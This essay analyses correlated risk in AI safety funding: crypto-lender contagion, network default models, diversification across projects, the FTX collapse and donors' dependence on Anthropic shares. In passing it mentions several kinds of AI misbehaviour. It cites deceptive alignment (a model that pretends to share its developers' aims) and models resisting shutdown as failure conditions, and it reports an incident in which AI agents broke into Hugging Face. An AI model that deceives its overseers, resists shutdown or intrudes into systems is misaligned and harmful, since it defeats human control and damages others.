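Voyager's customers may have reasoned this way when Celsius stopped paying, but Voyager did have a disastrous loan, so we can't tell from its case whether inference alone would have been enough. Austria offers a cleaner test. In *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers*, Saggese, Sigmund and colleagues (2026) used a regulatory register to identify the accounts of 12 Austrian crypto firms. They compared each day's flows after the FTX crisis began with the previous 45 days, allowing for changes in crypto prices. Small customers withdrew unusually large amounts, especially of bitcoin and ether and especially between 8 and 12 November. The Austrian firms were solvent, and transfers between them were negligible, so one could hardly have caused another to fail.

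Saggese and colleagues had to guess which customers were small from their trading patterns, and they could not observe motives. Large players deposited money on some of the same days, possibly because the firms were adding to their own holdings. Still, customers seemed to distinguish between kinds of trouble. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the clearest reaction was in USDC, a stablecoin with reserves at that bank, while flows of bitcoin and ether barely changed.

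A run by inference can damage a sound business. *When the Peg Breaks* (2026) models crypto "vaults", funds that spread deposits over several lending markets. If one market suffers losses, the vault has to pay departing depositors from its sound markets. Enough withdrawals drain a sound market of cash, which traps the money other vaults had put there, and those vaults' depositors start to leave too. Depositors may also flee a vault with no losses because its manager runs a damaged one. Borrowers in the sound markets then pay much higher interest and depositors have to wait for their money, although no loan there has gone bad.

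Runs of this kind are contagion in the narrow sense. Altruistic organisations have no depositors, but their donors can make the same inference that depositors make in a run, as some did about effective altruism after FTX collapsed.

### Debts that absorb small losses and spread large ones

Would the lenders have been safer with more links between them, or fewer? Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, show that it depends on the size of the loss. In their basic model, n firms each owe the others a total of y and are owed the same amount. Each firm also earns a and owes v to outsiders, such as depositors or staff, whom it must pay first. In a normal year it therefore has a buffer of a − v. Then one firm suffers a loss of ε. The critical size is

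ε* = n(a − v),

which is all the firms' buffers added together. If debts between firms are large enough, the safest network for losses below ε* is one in which every firm owes every other an equal amount. The most fragile is a ring, in which each firm owes everything to the next. Above ε*, the fully linked network becomes as fragile as the ring, and both do worse than a network split into nearly separate groups.

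In a hypothetical example, four firms each have a buffer of 1, owe 4 to the others and are owed 4 by them. The critical loss is 4, and firm A loses 3.5.

In the ring, A receives 4 from D, adds its buffer of 1 and subtracts the loss, which leaves 1.5 for B instead of 4. B adds its buffer and pays C 2.5. C does the same and pays D 3.5. D adds its buffer and can pay A in full, so A, B and C default. If all four firms are linked to each other, A splits the same 1.5 equally and pays each of the others 0.5 instead of 1.33. Each loses 0.83, which its buffer can absorb, so only A defaults.

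Now suppose A loses 5. In the fully linked network, A can pay the others nothing, so each loses at least 1.33, more than its buffer, and all four firms default. If the firms had instead formed two separate pairs, only A and its partner would have defaulted.

| Network | Defaults after a loss of 3.5 | Outsiders' loss | Defaults after a loss of 5 | Outsiders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
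| Two separate pairs | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| All four linked | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The pairs save two firms from the larger loss by leaving more of it with people outside the network. Acemoglu and colleagues count this as an improvement because each default also destroys a project that would have paid off later, while the money lost is the same amount whoever bears it. At the crypto platforms, the outsiders included hundreds of thousands of ordinary depositors, who might not see this as an improvement.

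The model also helps explain why falling prices and bad debts were so dangerous together. If p firms suffer a loss at once, the critical size for each loss is n(a − v)/p. When two of the four firms are hit, it drops from 4 to 2. A market-wide fall in prices hits many firms at once and also shrinks the buffers meant to absorb the losses.

The events of 2022 don't test the theorem, since nobody can rerun them with a different pattern of loans. The model also leaves out runs and forced selling, so it probably understates how easily a crisis spreads. But the rescues do illustrate its main point. Money from FTX and Alameda could help BlockFi and Voyager through a loss small enough for FTX to cover, but it also tied them to FTX, which was about to suffer a loss too large for it to cover.

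AI safety groups rarely owe each other money, but they could promise to support one another, which would work in a similar way. Suppose four groups each have a reserve of $1 million and agree to cover one another's losses. If one loses a $3.5 million grant, the four reserves together can replace it. But if a funder they share withdraws $1.5 million from each, none of them has anything to spare for the others.

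## When joint failure matters to someone who maximises expected good

Protecting against joint failure takes money away from the projects that look best. Many AI safety donors try to maximise *expected good*, which they calculate by multiplying the good each possible outcome would do by its probability and adding up the results. Such a donor prefers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives to the certainty of saving 90, because 10% of 1,000 is 100. In *Most donors get risk wrong*, the donation adviser Lewars (2026) recommended spreading gifts over safe and risky projects. A commenter asked, "Why not donate all their money to the single highest-EV [expected value] opportunity?" Lewars replied that this was defensible, but that he would not recommend it.

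The commenter has a good case, because correlation doesn't change an expected total. Suppose two projects each have a 50% chance of success.

| Relation between the projects | Neither succeeds | Exactly one | Both | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly negative correlation | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| No correlation | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1 |
| Perfect correlation | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1 |

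If each success saves 1,000 lives, the two projects save 1,000 lives on average in every row. A donor who chose a slightly worse project to reduce the correlation would save fewer lives on average.

### When two successes are worth less than twice one

This objection assumes that the second success does as much good as the first. Let v₁ be the good done by one success and v₂ the good done by two. If each project succeeds with probability p, and both succeed with probability P₂, the expected good is

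2p·v₁ + P₂(v₂ − 2v₁).

The first term values each success as if it were the only one, and the second adjusts for cases where both projects succeed. Correlation affects only P₂, which equals p² + ρp(1 − p), the same formula as for two bonds defaulting together. Higher correlation therefore lowers expected good if two successes are worth less than twice as much as one, and raises it if they are worth more. The results for p = 50% are as follows.

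| Value of success | One success | Both | Expected good, no correlation | Expected good, perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits add up | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second adds half as much | 1 | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| One is enough | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

So even a risk-neutral donor can care about correlation. The commenter's rule is right only for the first of the four rows.

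Most AI safety projects are small enough to belong in the first row when judged one at a time, but they may not belong there when one shock could hit them all. If 50 of 100 similar projects succeed, one more success is worth about as much as the last. But a shock that makes all 100 fail takes the total from 50 to zero, and the value of a success can change a great deal over that range. Suppose the good done grows with the square root of the number of successes. A hundred independent projects, each with a 50% chance of success, do about 7.1 units of good on average. If they all succeed or fail together, they do 10 units half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 5. This difference matters to a donor deciding how much of the field should depend on one funder, though a donor comparing two small grants can safely ignore it.

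### Do altruistic returns compound?

*Uncorrelated Bets* defends diversification with a different argument, based on growth over time. It compares two hypothetical shares. Each year, "Tesla" has a 95% chance of growing tenfold and a 5% chance of becoming worthless, while "Google" has an even chance of doubling or staying the same. Tesla's expected value after a year is 9.5 times the stake, and Google's is 1.5 times. But an investor who puts everything into Tesla every year has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after a century. The post concludes that altruists should also give up some expected value for steadier results.

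One commenter objected that investors can reinvest their gains, whereas the benefits of most altruistic projects go to the people they help. A child vaccinated this year stays vaccinated even if next year's project fails. The commenter wrote that "we just want the highest EV bets" (EV is expected value), except when the movement is trying to increase its own resources. Another replied that people and reputation compound, since good people and a good name attract more of both. A third agreed that most decisions affect the movement's reputation but doubted that many organisations include this in their calculations.

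The objection is right about direct benefits. Even where returns compound, growth alone doesn't make correlation harmful. Suppose the movement splits all its resources each year between two projects, each with an even chance of tripling its half or losing it. Expected resources grow by 50% a year whatever the correlation, reaching about 58 times their original level after ten years. With perfect correlation, the movement has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having anything left by then, compared with about 1 in 18 with no correlation. The expected value is the same because the correlated movement, if it survives, has 59,049 times its original resources. The economist Paul Samuelson used examples like this to argue against the Kelly criterion, a rule for maximising long-run growth that the post refers readers to. Following the rule usually leaves a gambler richer, but it can lower the expected value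 of what the gambler cares about.

But no movement could make good use of 59,049 times its present resources. If it could use at most ten times its present resources, the uncorrelated projects would be worth 58 times as much as the correlated ones. Compounding makes correlation matter because it leads to outcomes so far apart that an extra dollar can't do the same amount of good in all of them.

Even so, the movement's main mistake in this example is staking everything it has, rather than choosing correlated projects. With the same ceiling, staking everything on uncorrelated projects is worth about 0.6 times its present resources, so it would do better to leave the money in the bank. Staking a quarter of its resources each year on just one such project would be worth about 2.8 times its present resources. When returns compound, keeping some resources in reserve can help more than finding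 less correlated projects.

### When one success is enough

Lower correlation is most valuable when any one of several efforts could prevent a disaster, since safeguards that always fail together protect no better than one. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend, against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI abilities or a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Three of the techniques are cheap to apply to current models (training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weak supervisor to train a stronger model), and all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Two others complement each other much better: *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human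 judge, and *representation engineering*, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. They share only one clear weakness, that a model may behave well in training and dangerously in new situations, though six of the seven techniques have it.

Dung and Mai call these ratings exploratory and uncertain. The ratings show whether a condition could defeat a technique but not how likely that condition is, so nobody can calculate a correlation from them. The one weakness that six techniques share might matter more than all the others combined. Debate also remains untested in the most capable general-purpose models, and it may not combine well with how companies train them.

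Still, the comparison supports the rule that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails for different reasons from the existing one. The commenter on Lewars's essay would reject this rule. Suppose a company's existing technique fails 10% of the time, and it can afford one more. Technique B also fails 10% of the time, but its failures correlate at 0.5 with those of the existing technique. Technique C fails 30% of the time, independently. The two techniques would fail together 5.5% of the time with B, but only 3% with C. C would remain the better choice until its failure rate reached 55%. If each technique protected against a different disaster of the same size, B would be better, because it works 90% of the time and C only 70%.

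The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) had already used this reasoning to defend the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's controversial work. It called the work "quite useful" because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions. This is a reason to fund a group even if its assumptions are probably wrong, as long as they have some chance of being right when everyone else's are wrong.

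### When several efforts must succeed

A safety method achieves nothing unless companies adopt it, and a law requiring them to use one achieves nothing until someone has found it. If a research programme and a campaign for such a law each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 25% if they are independent and 50% if they are perfectly correlated. A donor who funds both should therefore want them to succeed in the same circumstances, and could, for example, choose a law that would require the method the researchers are working on.

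The effect of correlation can depend on whether it is within a company or between companies. Within one company, a single working safeguard may be enough to stop a disaster, so correlation between safeguards does harm by making them more likely to fail together. Across five companies, every company has to avoid causing a disaster. If each has a 10% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does so is 41% if their risks are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. Correlation between companies therefore helps if one disaster would be as bad as five. If the damage from separate disasters adds up, it makes no difference to the expected damage.

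Other goals need some successes but not all. Suppose ten projects each have a 20% chance of success. If the goal needs three successes, perfect correlation lowers the chance of reaching it from 32%, the figure for independent projects, to 20%, but if it needs four, perfect correlation raises the chance from 12% to 20%. A donor who doesn't know whether safety needs three breakthroughs or four can't tell from these figures whether correlation is bad.

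Dickens (2022), in *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*, had the same difficulty with a model in which there is either enough alignment research when transformative AI arrives or too little. Extra research then has value only if the field would otherwise fall just short, so the answer depends heavily on forecasts of both AI progress and the research needed. Dickens preferred to model researchers as drawing ideas from an urn, with the most promising ideas drawn first and any idea possibly being the one they need.

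The urn describes early research well, when one good idea could make many failed ones irrelevant. It fits less well once researchers have found a workable method and companies, regulators and inspectors all have to do their part. Correlation is therefore probably more harmful among research programmes than among the steps needed to put one programme's results into practice. The benefits of many other projects, such as training programmes, add up, and the commenter's rule works well enough for those as long as the field can employ everyone they train.

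### Losses that end later opportunities

A failure can also do harm by removing a choice a donor would have wanted later. A commenter on *Uncorrelated Bets* compared a charity that is better now with one that might become better later but could go bust if nobody funds it in the meantime.

Suppose a grant to charity X does 10 units of good every year. A grant to charity Y does 8 units this year and is equally likely to do 20 or 8 next year, and the donor will know which before giving again. If the donor funds X now and Y survives anyway, next year's grant will do 15 units on average, because the donor can choose Y if it would do 20 and X if not. The expected total over both years is then 25 units. If Y closes, the donor can only fund X again, and the total is 20. Funding Y now keeps it open and gives an expected total of 8 + 15, or 23, provided that X can survive a year without the grant.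 The donor should therefore fund Y, even though it does less good this year, if Y would otherwise have more than a 40% chance of closing.

A donor can switch only to a project that still exists, so Y is worth more as a fallback if it doesn't depend on the same things as X. If one scandal would ruin both charities, Y will be gone when the donor most needs an alternative to X. Dung and Mai make a similar case for keeping alignment methods in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, developers would benefit from having another training method ready.

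This argument is weaker for losses that people can repair. When a research group closes, its papers remain and its staff can work elsewhere, so a new group might replace it within a year or two. A specialised team or a government's trust may take much longer to rebuild. An AI catastrophe could end all later opportunities, which makes the argument strongest for the last safeguards against one. A donor making an ordinary grant has to estimate how long a replacement would take and whether there is time for it.

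The commenter also suggested that turning down Y might discourage people from founding similar charities, which would leave donors with fewer options later. Small grants to unfashionable projects could keep such founders interested, though the effect would be hard to measure.

### Money that is available when it does most good

Many donors invest their money for years before giving it away. Christiano (2013), in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, argues that small donors can mostly ignore how much their own wealth varies, but should care whether it rises and falls with everyone else's. When markets fall, other donors lose money too, so the best projects run short of money and each remaining dollar does more good. He points out that this effect is missing from the common view that small donors should ignore risk because one person's money hardly affects how much good the next dollar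 can do.

Let M be the money a donor will have and G the good that an extra dollar will do at that time. If the donor is too small to affect G, the expected good is

E[M] × E[G] + Cov(M, G),

where E means the expected value and Cov the covariance. The covariance is negative if the donor tends to be rich when money does least good.

Suppose the AI safety movement has an even chance of being rich or poor in five years. An extra dollar does 0.8 units of good if the movement is rich and 1.2 if it is poor. A donor can choose among three investments with the same expected payoff.

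| Investment | If the movement is rich | If the movement is poor | Expected money | Expected good (million units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises and falls with the movement's wealth | $150 million | $50 million | $100 million | 90 |
| Safe | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | 100 |
| Moves against the movement's wealth | $50 million | $150 million | $100 million | 110 |

Holding the same assets as other donors reduces the expected good this donor does by 10%. The donor should prefer the safe investment even if it pays up to 10% less on average. But the size of the effect depends on how much more good a dollar does when the movement is poor, and that figure is a guess. If G were 0.95 and 1.05 instead of 0.8 and 1.2, the reduction would be only 2.5%.

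Lewars thinks the effect matters now because so much of the movement's money depends on the value of AI companies. If that value crashed, he argues, most of the funding would fall at once, just when a philanthropic dollar was worth the most. He accepts that donors who sell their AI shares may end up with less to give. Christiano was more willing to take risks. He thought shares had paid so much more than safer assets in the past that most altruists should still hold them, even though they move with the market. The two positions are compatible if donors sell shares in AI companies and buy shares in other industries.

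A different argument favours keeping the AI shares. Roth Tran (2015) proposes in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* that a foundation that fights lung cancer might buy more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor would. If smoking increases, the shares rise and the foundation has more money when more smokers need help. She calls this *mission hedging*. It works only if a dollar does more good when the problem is larger, as with an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed percentage of smokers to quit. The gain must also outweigh any loss of expected return and any unwanted exposure to the overall market. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*, which Dickens uses for his work on AI, notes that Roth Tran's conditions are too broad to give much practical guidance, so it adds narrower assumptions.

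AI shares might work the same way for a safety donor, rising when AI progress is fast and safety work is urgent. Dickens tested how closely such a hedge would follow progress. Across all industries from 1973 to 2013, the correlation between an industry's revenue and the return on its shares averaged about 0.2, and it was close to zero after he removed market-wide movements. The correlation between semiconductor shares and scores on AI tests was 0.17, barely above the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He thought a carefully built hedge might reach a correlation of 0.5 at most.

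Dickens's estimates of the volatility of AI progress average about 13% a year, and he compared portfolios with a volatility of 30%. If the value of a safety dollar rises in proportion to AI progress, the covariance formula gives the hedge a value of about 0.8% a year (0.2 × 30% × 13%) at a correlation of 0.2, and about 2% at a correlation of 0.5. Dickens found that a diversified portfolio with borrowed money usually did better, because its higher expected return outweighed a benefit of this size.

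His result depends on assumptions he calls weak, especially the one about how the value of safety money changes with progress. The AI test scores end in 2019, before AI made up much of the chip industry's sales, so the correlation may be higher now. A donor who distrusts borrowing, as the history of LTCM suggests they should, will also find the alternative to the hedge less attractive.

There is also a limit to how many donors can use the same hedge. Christiano notes that if all the supporters of a cause concentrate on one investment and it fails, they go broke together, and the cause runs short of money just when they have none to give. The first safety donor to buy AI shares may gain a useful hedge, but one who buys them when the movement already holds a lot of AI wealth mostly adds to its dependence on one industry. For that later donor, the case for diversifying seems stronger than the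 case for hedging.

### How much to pay for lower correlation

The value of lower correlation depends on what success is meant to achieve. Suppose a donor already supports one project with a 50% chance of success and can add one of two others at the same cost. The first option also has a 50% chance of success and a correlation of 0.3 with the existing project. The second is independent of the existing project but less likely to succeed. How high must its chance of success be for it to be the better choice?

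| Value of success | Lowest acceptable chance for the independent project |
|---|---|
| One is enough | 35% |
| Second adds half as much | 45% |
| Benefits add up | 50% |
| Both are needed | 65% |

In the first case, the donor should accept a large drop in the project's own chance of success to make it independent. In the last case, the independent project is worth choosing only if it is considerably better than the correlated one.

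The relevant correlation is between a grant and everything else the movement does, including what other people fund. Lewars warns that a donor who makes five grants, each with a 4% chance of a big success, has an 82% chance of getting none. This may disappoint the donor, but it doesn't harm the movement if hundreds of other people are funding different long shots. A small donor can even diversify the movement by giving everything to one project that others neglect. A funder that supplies half the field's money can't rely on others to diversify, because its own choices largely determine how diversified the field is.

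The donor also needs evidence that the alternative is less correlated. Suppose one success is enough, and the donor picks a project with a 35% chance because it looks independent. If its correlation turns out to be 0.3, the same as that of the project it replaced, the chance of at least one success falls from 67.5% to about 60%.

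## If a major funder fails

In early 2022 the AI safety movement had two very large donors whose fortunes came from different industries. Sam Bankman-Fried had made his in cryptocurrency, and Dustin Moskovitz had made his from Facebook and Asana, an office software company. By the end of the year Bankman-Fried had nothing left to give, and Open Philanthropy, which handled most of Moskovitz's giving, had cut back its plans.

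### What the Future Fund promised and paid

Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX funded the Future Fund, which opened in February 2022. Its staff planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought they could in principle spend up to $1 billion. By the end of June they had announced 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and by September the total was about $160 million. Only part of this was for AI safety, since the fund also supported work on pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future.

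Outside experts with their own budgets chose many of the grants. They didn't have to agree with the fund's staff or with each other, which gave some protection against shared mistakes. But all the money came from the same source, so this arrangement didn't protect against losing it.

On 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Future Fund's team resigned. They warned that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". The fund's published totals combined money it had paid with money it had only promised, so they don't show how much grantees lost. The losses were uneven. Some groups had already received everything they were due, while some people had left their jobs because they had been promised grants. Nonlinear, an organisation that helps start AI safety projects, offered emergency grants of less than $10,000 to grantees who needed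 money at once, which suggests that some of them had little cash available.

In September 2022 the Future Fund announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI, but it collapsed before it could award them. Open Philanthropy ran a similar but smaller contest in 2023, with prizes totaling $225,000.

Grantees could also lose money they had already received. Under American law, the managers of a bankrupt company can demand the return of gifts made in the previous two years if the company was insolvent or was defrauding its creditors. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, decided to return a $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several of effective altruism's main organisations, agreed in 2023 to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.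 FTX's new managers also asked a court for records of $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

A fraudulent donor can do more damage than one who only loses a fortune. Suppose a donor promises a group $1 million, pays $600,000 and then fails, by which time the group has spent $500,000. If the donor has only lost a fortune, the group is $400,000 short of what it was promised. If a bankruptcy court also orders the group to return the $600,000, it has only $100,000 left to repay it. The group would lose any reserve it had built from that donor's money when it most needed it.

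### Two fortunes that fell together

The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 33% in 2022. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell 64%, almost exactly as much as bitcoin. Asana's fell more than 80%.

In July 2022, before FTX failed, Open Philanthropy reduced its planned gifts that year to charities recommended by GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million, mainly because the stock market had fallen. These charities work on global health rather than AI safety, but the same fortune funded both. In November, after FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its work on long-term risks, including AI. It lifted the pause in January 2023 but kept a higher standard for grants. It also invited applications from groups that had lost Future Fund money. The obvious funder to replace FTX therefore had more applicants and less to spend.

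There had been some warning that the two fortunes might fall together. In January 2022, a month before the Future Fund opened, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Tobias Adrian, Tara Iyer and Mahvash Qureshi reported that the correlation between daily movements of bitcoin and the S&P 500 had risen from 0.01 in 2017 to 2019 to 0.36 in 2020 and 2021.

Greater volatility alone could hardly have produced this rise. Under the correction Forbes and Rigobon used for stock markets, the variance of one of the two assets would have had to rise nearly 1,500-fold to turn a correlation of 0.01 into 0.36. Share prices swung more widely after the pandemic began, but by far less than that. The two markets had become more closely linked, perhaps because the same investors now held both. The IMF economists also estimated that bitcoin accounted for about a sixth of the S&P 500's volatility during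 the pandemic. That figure doesn't prove bitcoin was moving shares, since a cause common to both markets could produce the same pattern.

A correlation of 0.36 would not have alarmed most people. If two donors have equal and equally volatile fortunes, their combined wealth is 71% as volatile as one fortune when the two are uncorrelated, and 82% as volatile when the correlation is 0.36. The second donor still reduces volatility, though less than a donor whose wealth was unrelated to technology. Daily correlations are also of little use for judging the risk of a slow fall that lasts a year. In 2022, rising interest rates pushed down both crypto prices and technology shares for months.

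The Future Fund lost everything because fraud destroyed FTX, not because of interest rates. A study of market prices could have found the common factor that hurt both donors, but not the fraud.

A donor who arrives and then disappears can leave a field worse off than if they had never come. Suppose an established funder supports 100 projects with $100 million. A new funder offers another $100 million, and 80 more projects start. Then the new funder collapses, and a stock market fall cuts the established funder's budget to $70 million, enough for 70 of the 180 projects, or 39%. Without the new funder, 70 of the original 100 could have continued. The extra projects still have some value, since some may be better than the ones they replace and their staff will have learned something. But people who gave up secure jobs for the field can't always return to them.

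### The same company behind several donors

By late 2026 the movement's main donors were linked by more than a shared exposure to technology. Three of them, whose fortunes came from a telephone service, a social network and a crypto exchange, had invested in the same AI company, Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who funds much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's work, led its first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried led the next round in 2022. FTX put in $500 million, as Fortune (2025) reported, and after it went bankrupt its managers sold shares for $884 million to help repay customers.

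The public does not know how much of Moskovitz's giving now depends on Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article reporting that he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. The stake was worth billions of dollars by November 2026. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so it may or may not be Good Ventures, the foundation through which the couple usually give.

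Most of the money that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, directs still comes from the couple. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) that it directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, that donors other than her and her husband supplied over $200 million of it, and that the two of them were approaching the rate of giving at which they would eventually use up their fortune. Coefficient was on course to give about $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview with Berger. As the couple spend down their fortune, newer donors will matter more, and many of the richest potential donors work at Anthropic.

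Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a gift worth $112 billion at that price, as Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company has also promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Including employees' gifts, which Anthropic matches, about a fifth of the company is meant for public benefit, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026).

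| Source of money | Approximate size | Share price it depends on | What could delay or prevent gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | Anthropic | Voluntary and revocable |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion (5% of $1.5 trillion) | Anthropic | No required minimum payout |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake | Billions | Anthropic | Unnamed nonprofit holds it |
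| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | $130 billion in late 2025 | OpenAI | Foundation also controls the company |

AI safety will receive only a fraction of this money, and nobody knows how much. Sataua (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the company's stock-market filing doesn't specify who will receive the founders' gifts or when. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic cited the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use of its Public Benefit Fund, and said that its own safety research would continue inside the company. Many employees are interested in global health or animal welfare. A research group that hires staff in expectation of these gifts is in much the same position as someone who left a job in 2022 because of a Future Fund promise, except that the Future Fund had named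 its grantees.

### Shares that donors cannot yet sell

A donor worried about owning too much of one company can sell some shares, but many of Anthropic's employees can't yet. Dina (2026) reports in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* that staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading. Pollard found that many could neither sell nor give away most of the rest until spring 2027. An amended filing, described in EconoTimes's *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), lists the dates when more shares may become available.

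These restrictions prevent selling, whereas Long-Term Capital Management was forced to sell. Employees can't worsen a fall in the share price by panic selling, but they also can't protect their planned gifts from it. When a restriction ends, many people with the same shares and the same reasons to diversify will be free to sell at once, which could lower the price. A donor who promises a grant in December and sells shares to pay for it in April bears several months of price risk, and so does the grantee if the promise depends on the share price.

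The first two days of trading showed how large that risk could be. Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November (*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, Stan, 2026) and at $88.91 the next day (*Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner, 2026). On paper, the founders' pledges rose from $112 billion to about $131 billion, then fell to $120 billion. That one-day fall of $11 billion was larger than the $7 billion Coefficient had ever given away.

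Other AI companies' shares had already fallen that autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite closed about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, even though American share indexes reached seven-month lows that day, so a fall across the sector need not pull down every AI company at once. But the rise is weak evidence about how the shares will behave in a long decline, because banks often set the opening price low enough to attract buyers.

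Founders often keep their shares because they would lose control by selling. Anthropic's founders have less reason to do so. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, whatever happens to their ordinary shares. Sataua adds that a founder keeps a say in how that share votes as long as he or she retains 2% of the ordinary shares held at the listing. The founders could therefore sell most of their stakes, or give them to charities that sell them, and still help run the company. They may still choose not to sell, either because a large sale might frighten other investors or because they expect the shares to rise.

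### Four donors and one share

Suppose four donors each supply a quarter of a field's budget, and three of them hold 80% of their wealth in the same stock. The stock falls by 60%, the rest of their wealth keeps its value, and every donor's gifts change in proportion to their wealth. Each of the three loses 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, of their wealth. Since they supply three-quarters of the budget, it falls by 0.75 × 48%, or 36%. If only one of the four donors held the stock, the budget would fall by 12%.

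| Donors who hold the share | Fall in the whole budget | Fall in money for new grants, if half the budget is already promised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 12% | 24% |
| 2 | 24% | 48% |
| 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 4 | 48% | 96% |

The last column assumes that the donors keep their existing promises and cut only new grants. With three donors exposed, a budget of $100 million falls to $64 million. If $50 million of it is already promised, the money for new grants drops from $50 million to $14 million. Established groups might hardly notice for a year or two, but almost every funder would be closed to new groups.

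Holding different shares would not reduce the expected loss, but it would make a large loss rarer. Suppose that each share has a 10% chance of falling by 60%. If the three donors hold the same share, the budget has a 10% chance of losing 36%. If they hold three different shares that fall independently, that chance drops to 0.1%, but the chance of some loss rises to 27%. This is an improvement if many groups could survive a cut of 12% but not one of 36%.

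The assumption of four equal donors is also optimistic. In 2025 Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money that Manifund counted from eight AI safety funders. If a single donor supplied that much and held 80% of its wealth in one stock, a 60% fall in the stock would cut the budget by 35%, almost the same as when three of four equal donors hold it. How well this example fits Coefficient depends on how much of the wealth behind it is in Anthropic, which nobody outside Coefficient and its donors knows.

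Gifts don't have to follow wealth as closely as this. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave GiveWell's charities $350 million, which was 30% less than it had planned but more than the $300 million of the year before. A foundation that usually gives away 5% of its assets each year can keep its grants level after its wealth halves by giving 10%, but not for long if the price stays low. Donors might also cut their giving by more than the calculation assumes, if a large loss makes them stop until they know how far the price will fall.

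### Does scrutiny of AI companies depend on their share prices?

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked two outside organisations to help analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research, which had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient the previous November. Berger told Smith that such expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", because governments move more slowly and companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves.

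The next large increase in philanthropic money was expected to come from the owners of AI companies. Stan (2026) warned in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". (A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else.) If AI shares crashed, there would be less money to examine AI companies. The companies might also be cutting their own safety staff then to save money, so outside checks could shrink when they were most needed.

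This describes the near future better than the present. Redwood's grant came from a grantmaker that still relied mainly on Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune began with Facebook, and it came a year before Anthropic went public. A fall in AI shares in 2026 would not take that grant away, though it could affect the next one.

Relying on these donors could also threaten an evaluator's independence. If it discovered a serious fault in Anthropic's models, it could lower the price of the shares that pay for its work. The direct effect on its income would be small. If the share price fell by 5%, and all its donors held 80% of their wealth in Anthropic and gave in proportion to that wealth, its income would fall by 4%. It could lose far more if those donors preferred not to fund groups that harmed the company. Without threatening anyone, they could sincerely believe that Anthropic was good for the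 world and choose to support research that fitted its plans, while giving very little to a campaign to stop the development of advanced AI.

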